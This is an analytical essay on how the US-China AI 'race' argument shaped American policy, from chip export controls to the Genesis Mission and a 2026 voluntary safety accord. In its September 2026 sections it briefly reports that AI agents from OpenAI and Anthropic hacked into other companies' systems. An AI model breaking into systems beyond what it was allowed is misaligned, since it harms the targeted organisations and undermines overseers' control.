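By 2017 America's rival was China. That May, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat China's best player at the board game Go, and two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American defence circles noticed at once. The contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank paid for an article in *The Atlantic* that compared the coming contest to the space race.

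In the same year that China published its AI plan, Altman reportedly warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money for OpenAI. His claim was at best unsupported, since the plan set targets for the AI industry and described no such project, and nobody has since produced public evidence of one.

Altman made the claim to the officials directly, and one of them later dismissed it as a sales pitch. No funding is known to have followed. Intelligence budgets are secret, so a small contract could have escaped notice, but a government investment of billions in a start-up would have been much harder to hide. OpenAI raised that kind of money from Microsoft instead.

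Whether Altman believed what he said is harder to judge. In September 2017 two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, emailed Altman and Musk about the danger of an "AGI dictatorship". They named Demis Hassabis of DeepMind as a possible dictator and warned Musk that he could become one too. They didn't mention China. This is only weak evidence about Altman, because he didn't write the email and its subject was who would control OpenAI. Brockman and Sutskever's question to Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", is more telling, because they worked closely with him and could not tell what motivated him.

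The account of the briefings comes from a 2026 article in Transformer, which retells a report in the *New Yorker*. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. But the article also criticises research groups that Coefficient Giving supported, so it does not simply defend its funder's allies.

### Facebook's warning and Schmidt's commission

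Mark Zuckerberg made his version of the race argument to the Senate in April 2018, when he called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". Two years earlier he had jogged through Tiananmen Square as part of an effort to get Facebook into China. By 2018 Facebook had little left to gain from pleasing the Chinese government, and Chinese apps were becoming real competitors, so his change of tone doesn't prove he was insincere.

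Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for years before Zuckerberg testified, partly because members disagreed about whether it should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. It is therefore hard to credit him with its failure to pass one in the years that followed. His warning about China didn't protect Facebook elsewhere. California passed its own privacy law in June 2018, and in 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion.

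Congress first gave the race argument official backing in 2018, when it set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, all of which sell computing services to the government. The commission's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, opens with a letter from the executive director, who describes the commission's mission from Congress as maintaining America's advantage in AI. He also thanks members of Congress and their staff for working closely with the commission to speed up the government's use of AI. Congress had therefore decided much of the conclusion before the commissioners began, and some of the people they later advised had helped with their work.

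Schmidt's commissioners described a race with China, but wrote that no comfortable historical reference captured what AI would do to national security and that the contest was unlike the race to the moon. According to Transformer, they still asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on the machines that make chips.

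The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but this was well short of a fivefold increase. The commission's effect on spending is hard to separate from that of others who promoted military AI. Mark Esper, Trump's defence secretary, had urged technology companies to work with the military on AI in 2019, citing China's ambitions, and the contractors Palantir and Scale AI had lobbied for a bigger budget.

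The commission's effect on export controls is easier to trace. The commissioners wanted to make it harder for China to produce chips at 16 nanometres or below, a measure of how finely a factory can build them, because they considered those chips the most useful for advanced AI. In December 2020 the Trump administration had set its threshold for SMIC, China's largest chip maker, at 10 nanometres. The rules that the Biden administration issued in October 2022 covered factories making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. The match doesn't prove that the commission influenced the rules, because the industry switched to a new type of transistor at about that size, and engineers in the Commerce Department could have chosen the number without reading the report. Still, such a specific threshold fits the commission's advice better than it fits a general call to get tough on China.

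### Why the Biden administration restricted chips

The rules of 7 October 2022 stopped American companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. They also restricted sales of chip-making equipment and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories. The speed limits were just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large AI models. Transformer lists trained models among the restricted goods, but the government did not control those until January 2025.

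Officials gave two kinds of reason at the time. The Commerce Department cited China's use of advanced computing to develop weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military planning and to carry out surveillance that violated human rights. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason in a speech. He said the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced chips. He called computing one of a few technologies that multiply a country's strength in many fields at once.

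Neither statement mentioned AGI. Officials may still have had it in mind, since American law lets the Commerce Department restrict exports on grounds of national security or foreign policy, and a forecast about superhuman machines would have been awkward to defend in court. Their careers give more reason to think they did. Transformer cites a report by *Wired* that traced the controls to a few people who had worked at both the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and sat on Schmidt's commission. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan also came from this circle and became White House advisers. In a 2020 paper for the centre, Buchanan had argued that AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and that computing power is the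 easiest of the three for governments to control.

People who thought this way already believed AI would be powerful when they joined the government, so they didn't need an executive to tell them. This counts against a popular account that frightened officials acted on what AI companies told them. ChatGPT came out seven weeks after the rules, and Transformer reports that serious worry about AGI spread among Biden's senior officials after its release. Worry that became common in 2023 can't have caused a decision made in 2022, though a few officials may have been worried earlier.

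The industry was also divided over the controls. Nvidia lost sales in China, one of its largest markets, and soon designed a slower chip that it could legally sell there.

Washington would probably have restricted a good deal of technology trade with China even without any belief in AGI. It put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, SMIC in 2020 and seven Chinese supercomputing organisations in 2021, each time for a plain military or security reason. It is harder to explain why officials wanted to limit the supply of AI chips to the whole Chinese economy. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report, notes that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing equipment that the commercial market does. China's army could therefore get enough chips for many purposes even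 if the controls worked well, so a purely military aim doesn't explain rules this broad.

The documents best support Sullivan's broader reason for the rules. An official could want China's whole AI industry to fall behind because AI would strengthen China's economy and army, without expecting a machine that could outthink everyone. Expectations about AGI may explain who worked hardest on the rules and why the rules singled out the chips used to train large models, but so far the evidence for that is what a handful of people believed before they took office.

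### After ChatGPT

Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He told senators that the technology could go "quite wrong" and proposed a new agency to license the most capable models, with the power to revoke licences. He also cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for international rules.

There is unusually good evidence of how lawmakers received Altman's testimony. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a plan for a law under which an independent body would license advanced AI, though Congress never passed one. Others had also suggested licences, and both senators were already critics of big technology companies, but the plan closely matched Altman's testimony and came within four months of it.

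President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 was weaker than the licensing Altman had asked for. Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and had to share the results of safety tests, but they didn't need permission. The White House had also been negotiating voluntary promises with seven companies since before the summer, so the order had several sources.

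Talk about AGI now moved in both directions between companies and policy researchers. In October 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, recommending that a group of democracies build powerful AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to do the same. Other countries could share the benefits if they joined. Amodei credited the strategy to a draft from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long-standing ties to the Pentagon, so the idea came from people who advised the government before it appeared in his essay.

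### China in the fight over SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for the risk of catastrophe before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had an interest in the result because it invests in AI start-ups. It paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had already argued in an essay that the greatest risk from AI was that China would achieve global dominance with it.

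The legislature passed the bill anyway in late August. A month later Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He wrote that the bill covered models based on their size and cost and ignored how people used them, so it could give the public false confidence while missing dangerous smaller models. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies but didn't mention China.

On the public record, the warning about China failed to persuade the lawmakers it was meant for, and there is no sign that it persuaded Governor Newsom, though he may have heard the argument in private. Other objections could have persuaded him. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Start-up founders and some academics complained that it would discourage people from sharing models openly. Newsom also worried about driving companies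 out of California, which was reason enough to hesitate even without the argument about China.

### What Biden's officials expected

Axios reporters wrote in January 2025, in a passage Transformer quotes, that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China, and that the administration had calculated each move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The officials were speaking anonymously and were about to leave office, when people tend to describe their decisions as more consistent than they were.

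In March 2025, six weeks after leaving the White House, Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein that extremely capable systems would quite likely arrive during Donald Trump's presidency. He disliked the term AGI and said he didn't know whether a system that met the usual definition would appear within four years, but he expected something like it. He thought the economic, military and intelligence benefits would be so great that America had to stay ahead. He compared AI with space, citing President Kennedy's 1962 speech on going to the moon, in which Kennedy said that whether space became a force for good or ill would depend on American leadership.

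The interview is the best evidence that a person with real influence over the policy expected something close to AGI soon. But Buchanan gave it more than two years after the first chip controls, and his forecasts may have changed a good deal as he watched the models improve. The interview is more relevant to the administration's final decisions. In its last full week, the administration issued a rule that limited how many AI chips most countries could buy and, for the first time, controlled the export of the most powerful trained models. Restricting a model makes most sense to someone who thinks the model itself may soon be a strategic asset. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply.

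### The recommendation of November 2024

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further than any of these officials when it asked Congress for a Manhattan Project to reach AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations that year. It also wanted long-term contracts for AI companies, and it wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill defence orders before all others. A company building an AI data centre could then have received scarce parts ahead of other buyers.

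Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military. The report, which runs to almost 800 pages, doesn't support his claim. It mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States build it. The technology chapter describes a Chinese government that wants to lead in AI, spends heavily on it and plans to use it in industry and war, but cites no Chinese decision, budget or project aimed at AGI. The chapter's own findings put the United States ahead in most of what a country would need:

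| Ingredient | Who led, according to the Commission | Supporting detail |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States and its allies | Chinese factories were about five years behind in mass-producing the best processors |
| Computing power | The United States | China planned to increase its total by about half between 2023 and 2025 |
| Cloud services | The United States | Three American companies had 67 per cent of the world market, and China's top three about 8 per cent |
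| AI models | The United States | China had many government-led and private efforts to develop its own |
| Data | Neither clearly | Each country had advantages in collecting and using it |

The document also refers to OpenAI's "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. This is a small sign that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the draft. The error has no bearing on China's intentions, but it is odd in a document recommending that Congress fund the most ambitious AI project in history.

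The commissioners might have had better evidence than they published, since they received classified briefings and could put some of it in a secret annex. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea, gave a different explanation in an interview with Axios (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them that it had moved ahead. This argument for acting without evidence would have served the United States well before the Soviet bomb of 1949 but badly during the missile gap. Applied consistently, it would also justify a crash programme in every technology that China might be developing in secret.

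Kuiken also argued that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had both worked through contracts with industry. Companies such as DuPont did build and run the atomic plants, but the government owned the plants and decided what they made. When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, he replied that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", which did not address whether either country could control it.

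Public testimony doesn't explain the recommendation either. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held six hearings for the 2024 report and heard 59 witnesses, but only one hearing was mainly about technology. The transcript of that hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists nine witnesses. Two came from RAND and two from CSET, and the others included a trade lawyer, a biotechnology expert and people from security and defence companies. None worked for a leading AI developer. The three panels covered Chinese technology in American networks, the Chinese military's use of AI and quantum technology, and commercial progress, and none had AGI as its subject. CSET's witness on the last panel reviewed Chinese investment in AI and the institutions behind it.

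Helberg's opening statement at that hearing is closer to the recommendation than the witness list is. He said that China has four times America's population, so if its workers became as productive as Americans, it could have an economy four times as large and perhaps a military to match. "So parity means the West is losing", he concluded, and he called for technological dominance. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every technology that raises productivity, so it gives no particular reason to build AGI. A country also can't stop another from becoming richer just by being first to one invention.

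The idea probably came from Silicon Valley. Harris and Harris write that people in the AI industry had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay brought it to a wider audience in June 2024. The Commission stopped updating its report that October, so it could have drawn on the essay. But Kuiken didn't mention Aschenbrenner to Axios, and the Commission wanted contracts with separate companies, while Aschenbrenner expected a merger under government control. The shared metaphor and the four-month gap are only weak evidence that the essay led to the Commission's proposal.

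Congress did not take up the recommendation quickly. In February 2025 commissioners were still passing the report around to members and officials, and Axios reported that Congress was mostly busy with a budget bill. The commissioners had reached bipartisan agreement, but funding proved much harder to get, and no law created the programme.

### The case for the controls without the analogy

Defenders of American policy can make a strong argument without invoking the Manhattan Project or AGI, because China competes hard even if it has no secret AGI programme. The Commission's chapter cites an estimate that the Chinese state put more than $150 billion into its chip industry from 2014, and a new government-backed fund had since raised another $47.5 billion. China was acquiring chip-making equipment both legally and illegally, and developing AI for unmanned weapons, military decisions and propaganda.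 Chips also matter in ordinary wars. After Russia invaded Ukraine, exporters in China and several other countries shipped it an estimated $4 billion worth of restricted chips, and the chips ended up in Russian weapons.

Defenders can also reply to the complaint that China's published plans contain little about AGI. Governments don't usually announce their most important military projects, and a plan written in 2017 is a poor guide to what leaders thought in 2024, after ChatGPT had surprised them as much as everyone else. These are good reasons not to treat the published plans as proof that China had no interest in AGI, but they aren't evidence for Helberg's claim that China was racing.

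The controls seem to have achieved some of what their supporters wanted. Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, two China specialists whom the Commission cites, judged that Chinese companies could not realistically acquire as many advanced chips as OpenAI, Google and Meta had. According to the chapter, China was unlikely to catch up in the best AI chips on its own, at least with existing technology.

They also reported that the controls had the drawback of pushing China to spend more on making its own chips and to develop them faster. Huawei had already replaced American technology it could no longer get. After the United States cut it off from Google's version of Android in 2019, it built its own operating system, which ran on more than 900 million devices five years later. It then claimed that nearly half of China's large language models were trained on its chips, though its own figures may be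 unreliable and programmers complained about bugs in its software.

On balance, the controls were a reasonable policy for a government that wanted to slow a military rival and protect a lead, and they would have been reasonable without any comparison to the atomic bomb. The same evidence doesn't support a crash programme. A lead in chips, computing power and models is worth protecting, but a wartime effort also requires grounds for thinking that AGI is near and that whoever builds it first will dominate, and the Commission assumed both claims.

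In March 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published *Two Loops*, a research paper that repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but focuses on a different contest, the use of AI in factories. Chinese companies are using AI across the country's manufacturing industry and collecting data that they can use to improve it. *Two Loops* warns that because openly available models need less computing power to run well, even successful limits on the chips used for training might not prevent China from gaining an advantage this way.

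## The Trump administration, from Stargate to the Super Intelligence Force

In a 25-minute phone call a few days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Sam Altman told him that the technology industry would achieve AGI during his presidency. Altman also said that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres, so that America would achieve AGI before China. The Japan Times attributes this account to three people familiar with the call. On 21 January, the day after the inauguration, Trump announced the project, Stargate, at the White House with the heads of the three companies beside him.

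### What the call explains

Altman's forecast came before the announcement and Trump heard it directly, but it is hard to say which decision it could have influenced. The companies planned to spend $500 billion of private money over four years, and by Altman's own account they had agreed on the first $100 billion before he spoke to Trump. Builders had been working on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, since 2024. Trump contributed by hosting the event and promising to use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity.

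Trump would probably have done both without hearing about AGI. He enjoys announcing big investments, and in December 2024 Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, had stood next to him in Florida and pledged to invest $100 billion in America. Helping data centres wasn't new either, since President Biden had signed an order on 14 January to lease federal land for them. The call better explains why Altman was so prominent at the event. Elon Musk, who had fallen out with Altman, was then one of Trump's closest advisers. At the inauguration Musk had a seat on the platform, while Altman was in an overflow room.

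Altman probably believed his forecast, because he had written publicly that month that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. His claim about the money is more doubtful. In their public statement, the companies described what they intended to invest. Musk, who was suing OpenAI, said they didn't have the money, which Altman denied.

Other executives wanted the new president's attention. On the day of the Stargate announcement, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan. Transformer reports that Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Altman, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Donors who give that much can usually get a hearing, so it is difficult to tell how much of their access came from what they said about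 AGI or China.

### A Manhattan Project in name

Chris Wright, the energy secretary, made his remark about "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge, where the original project had separated uranium. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was there too, for an event where government scientists tried the company's models. In May 2025 the Energy Department posted on X that AI was the next Manhattan Project and that the United States would win. The department had its own reason to like the comparison, since it would be the obvious agency to run a new Manhattan Project. It descends from the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime bomb complex, and it still owns the laboratories at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos.

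On 24 November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to boost science through AI. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that members of the administration also compared the mission's scale to the Apollo programme's.

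The Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in science. The Energy Department is to bring together its supercomputers and the government's scientific data, train specialised models on the data, and connect them to laboratories where robots carry out experiments. Scientists would use the system to work on problems such as fusion power and critical minerals. The order doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the programme would make sense even if neither were ever built. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had asked for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, and Trump took up the comparison without adopting that goal.

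The order also provided no money, and it repeatedly made the work conditional on available funds. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, counts $320 million in awards for the computing platform and $294 million on offer to teams of researchers. Together these come to between 1 and 2 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money, and most of it came from the Energy Department's ordinary budget.

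For 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis and build AI supercomputers. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* explains that the $1.2 billion came out of the department's Office of Science. That office would get $7.1 billion, a cut of 13 per cent by FedScoop's figures, so the two offices together would have about as much as the Office of Science had alone in 2026. The House spending bill included no money for the new office.

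| | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb | Doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years, starting with 26 challenges |
| Money | $2.2 billion, or $30 billion to $50 billion today | About $614 million awarded or on offer, before any 2027 funding |
| Powers | Priority over other war work for scarce materials | Coordination of existing programmes under existing law |
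| Ownership | The government owned the plants and the bombs | Agreements with companies, universities and laboratories decide who owns the results |
| Leading technology | Developed inside the project | Developed mostly by private companies |

IFP wants the department to choose fewer goals, and points out that the Manhattan Project had one. But ownership is a more important difference between the Manhattan Project and Genesis, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia own the models and chips that Genesis needs. They are among at least 24 organisations that have signed agreements with the department. Members of its consortium are supposed to contribute computing power, AI services or expertise in return for access to government data and facilities.

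The comparison can reasonably be defended, because Trump claimed the Manhattan Project's urgency and ambition without mentioning its budget, and he set short deadlines. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the system on one of them. Nine months later, *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* (Malmgren, 2026) still used the comparison and predicted a scientific revolution in its subtitle.

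The comparison probably didn't produce the programme, though. Biden's Energy Department had already proposed a similar one, called FASST, which never got beyond planning. In July 2025 the Trump administration had also promised to create the world's largest and best collection of scientific data for AI (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*). The comparison with the Manhattan Project may have helped to turn these plans into a presidential order, but the House still did not fund a new office.

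### What the companies asked for

The administration's main statement of AI policy was the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In his first week in office, Trump had ordered his advisers to write it, and companies sent in suggestions that March. According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy.

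Anthropic's submission was unusual in giving a date. It expected systems that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, and used that forecast to argue for testing models and keeping chips from China. The three companies' main requests had different results:

| Request | Who made it | Result in the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more electricity for data centres | All three | Included |
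| More use of AI by the government | All three | Included |
| Federal law to override state AI rules | OpenAI and Google | Partly: agencies would take a state's AI rules into account when awarding money |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | OpenAI and Google | Left out, though Trump supported it in a speech the same day |
| Government tests for national security risks | Anthropic | Included |
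| Tighter controls on chips | Anthropic | Included as better enforcement, just after the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell more chips to China |

This is a good result for the companies, but mostly weak evidence of their influence. Trump had declared an energy emergency and promised to cut regulation before any of them wrote to the administration. The plan opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI, but his January order had already made American dominance the aim of AI policy, so the companies were using the administration's own language when they wrote in March. Adoption of their request for copyright freedom would have been stronger evidence, because the request was specific and valuable to them, but the plan did not include it.

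Anthropic's predicted date seems to have had little effect on the plan, which sets no deadline for AGI and proposes tests that would be sensible for the AI of 2025. Officials who expected a machine with a Nobel laureate's abilities within two years would have had reason to add emergency measures.

Companies may have had more influence through appointments than through their submissions. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Both took the job with views like those of many investors, and they would probably have written a similar plan even without any submissions.

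### Racing by deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks this policy makes every country less safe. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether deregulation would help win it. He thinks this depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules slow companies down a lot, and that extra speed protects a country more than the lost rules would have.

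He disputes the assumption of a lasting lead by citing a measure on which the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He also disputes the idea that rules slow companies down, arguing that clear ones reduce uncertainty for investors and that environmental standards helped to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. He answers the third assumption by arguing that deregulation would increase the dangers from hacking and disinformation first, then from easier access to biological weapons, and eventually from AGI that nobody could control. When one country drops its rules, others have a reason to drop theirs, which leaves all of them more exposed.

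Abiri is most convincing about how quickly AI spreads. His measure relies on users' ratings of chatbot answers, which may miss differences on harder tasks, but evidence of an American lead of several years is hard to find. His comparison with cars is weaker, because emissions rules pushed manufacturers towards a product that customers wanted to buy, and a safety test for AI doesn't do that. A supporter of deregulation could also argue the opposite, that a shrinking gap makes every month of speed matter more. That would be right if the first country to build AGI gained a permanent advantage, so Abiri can't settle the matter with evidence about leads in today's AI.

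The administration had already made the case against his view. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Sacks said that DeepSeek's R1 showed how competitive the AI race was, and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI because it "hamstrung" American companies. But the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order in July 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked it, so Sacks was justifying the decision after the fact. The order had mainly required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, which can't have slowed them much.

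Congress was harder to persuade. In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, an enormous budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the ban was there and would have opposed it. In July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

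In December 2025 Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He again cited a race with America's adversaries. The episode supports Abiri's claim that politicians use talk of a race to argue for deregulation, but almost every senator rejected the most ambitious attempt. According to Transformer, Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz then backed a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who favour AI and opposes policies that it believes would help China.

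### From withholding chips to selling them

Several of Trump's advisers talked about a race without believing that AGI was close. In remarks quoted by Transformer, Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and "effectively proven wrong". He and Sacks thought of winning in terms of market share. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China more reason to make its own.

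The administration's policy on selling AI chips to China changed several times in 2025. In April it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with Biden's rules. In July it agreed to allow the sales again, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House. In December Trump allowed sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, on condition that the US government received 25 per cent of the money.

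Huang's meeting is good evidence of when the administration heard his case and how it responded. He had argued for months that the controls were losing America a market and helping Chinese chip makers, and the new policy was what he had asked for. But trade talks are a strong rival explanation for the July decision. The United States was negotiating with China over rare-earth magnets, which American factories needed, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the chip sales to that deal. Scepticism about AGI made the concession easier because officials who saw chips as an ordinary export had less to fear from selling them.

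The case for selling chips to China also depended on China wanting to buy them. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from using the H20 soon after Trump allowed its sale, which suggests that they understood the danger of depending on American chips. Nvidia could still earn money from China, but Sacks's larger aim was to keep Chinese developers tied to American technology, which would require the cooperation of a government that is trying to avoid that dependence.

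### The warnings of September 2026

*Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"* (Pantazi, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Altman, Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all called for slower AI development. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had said he thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

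Trump responded on 14 September with a series of posts calling the fears a hoax. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he compared them to the investigation into his links with Russia and to climate change. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that slowing down would throw away America's lead over China. He saw attempts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

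He also asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. The question is a good one because people are usually more believable when they argue against their own interests. One cynical answer is that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin small ones. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested another, that the warnings were a coordinated operation connected with the elections and with competition from free, openly available models. But the executives had asked for slower development of the most advanced AI, which would hurt the leading companies most. At the time, OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion from investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

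Some of the other evidence of sincerity is weak. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies selling shares list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its own share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety. On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

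Jensen Huang had been arguing against such alarm for more than a year. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about the dangers of AI. In January 2026 he complained that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world, which he said might frighten away the investment needed to make AI safer. By that September, the sums OpenAI and Anthropic expected to raise gave little sign that investors were frightened. Huang also has a clear financial interest, since slower AI development would mean fewer chip sales. On 14 September Trump phoned him during an on-stage interview in Los Angeles, and the audience heard the president say over a loudspeaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

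### The AI Force and the accord

On 19 September Trump announced an "AI Force". He said he was forming it "much like I did [the] Space Force", the military branch for operations in space (Klippenstein, 2026, *Trump Announces New “AI Force”*). He didn't say what it would do, what it would cost or where in the government it would sit. In a post quoted in *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry* (Graham, 2026), he promised that the government would "cherish" and help AI, while also looking out for "BAD". He said the existing courts would deal with any bad behaviour.

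The comparison with the Space Force was misleading, because Congress created that branch by law in 2019 and the "Super Intelligence Force" turned out to be a committee. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its other members, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), include Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. They are to coordinate the government's work so that America keeps its lead, and to consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations. As with the Genesis Mission, the name suggested a much larger undertaking than Trump set up.

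The force takes its name from an order Trump gave on 29 September, which told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He also asked Congress to put the change into law. Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'* that the term already had a technical meaning. The change could confuse debates about regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, by which he means AI that is more capable than humans and can operate beyond their control. Under Trump's order, the same word also covers a program that sorts letters. The new term also contrasts oddly with Krishnan's view that even AGI was not close.

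The same day, Trump had lunch at the White House with the leaders of the AI industry and released a one-page safety agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* lists the four things it asks of a company:

- An outside auditor checks whether its controls on AI work as intended.
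- An independent committee of its board receives the auditors' reports.
- Its own controls monitor models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons.
- An internal team makes sure that all of this is working.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. The reports go to the company's own board. Biden's order had required companies to send their safety results to the government, so in this respect the accord is weaker than the rule Trump revoked on his first day. The accord leaves room for future laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

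Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. But he turned down cooperation with China on the issue, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Earlier in the year American and Chinese officials had been considering formal talks about AI, with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, leading the American side. Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

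### What promises and warnings achieved

The warnings may have helped to bring about the accord, since Trump hosted it only 15 days after calling them a hoax. But its terms fit the recent hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents better than they fit the warnings. The companies promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and nothing in the accord matches the executives' call to slow down. Elections were also five weeks away, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes growing local opposition to data centres as a problem for Republicans. The hacking and the elections would have given Trump reason to act even if no executive had warned him about human extinction.

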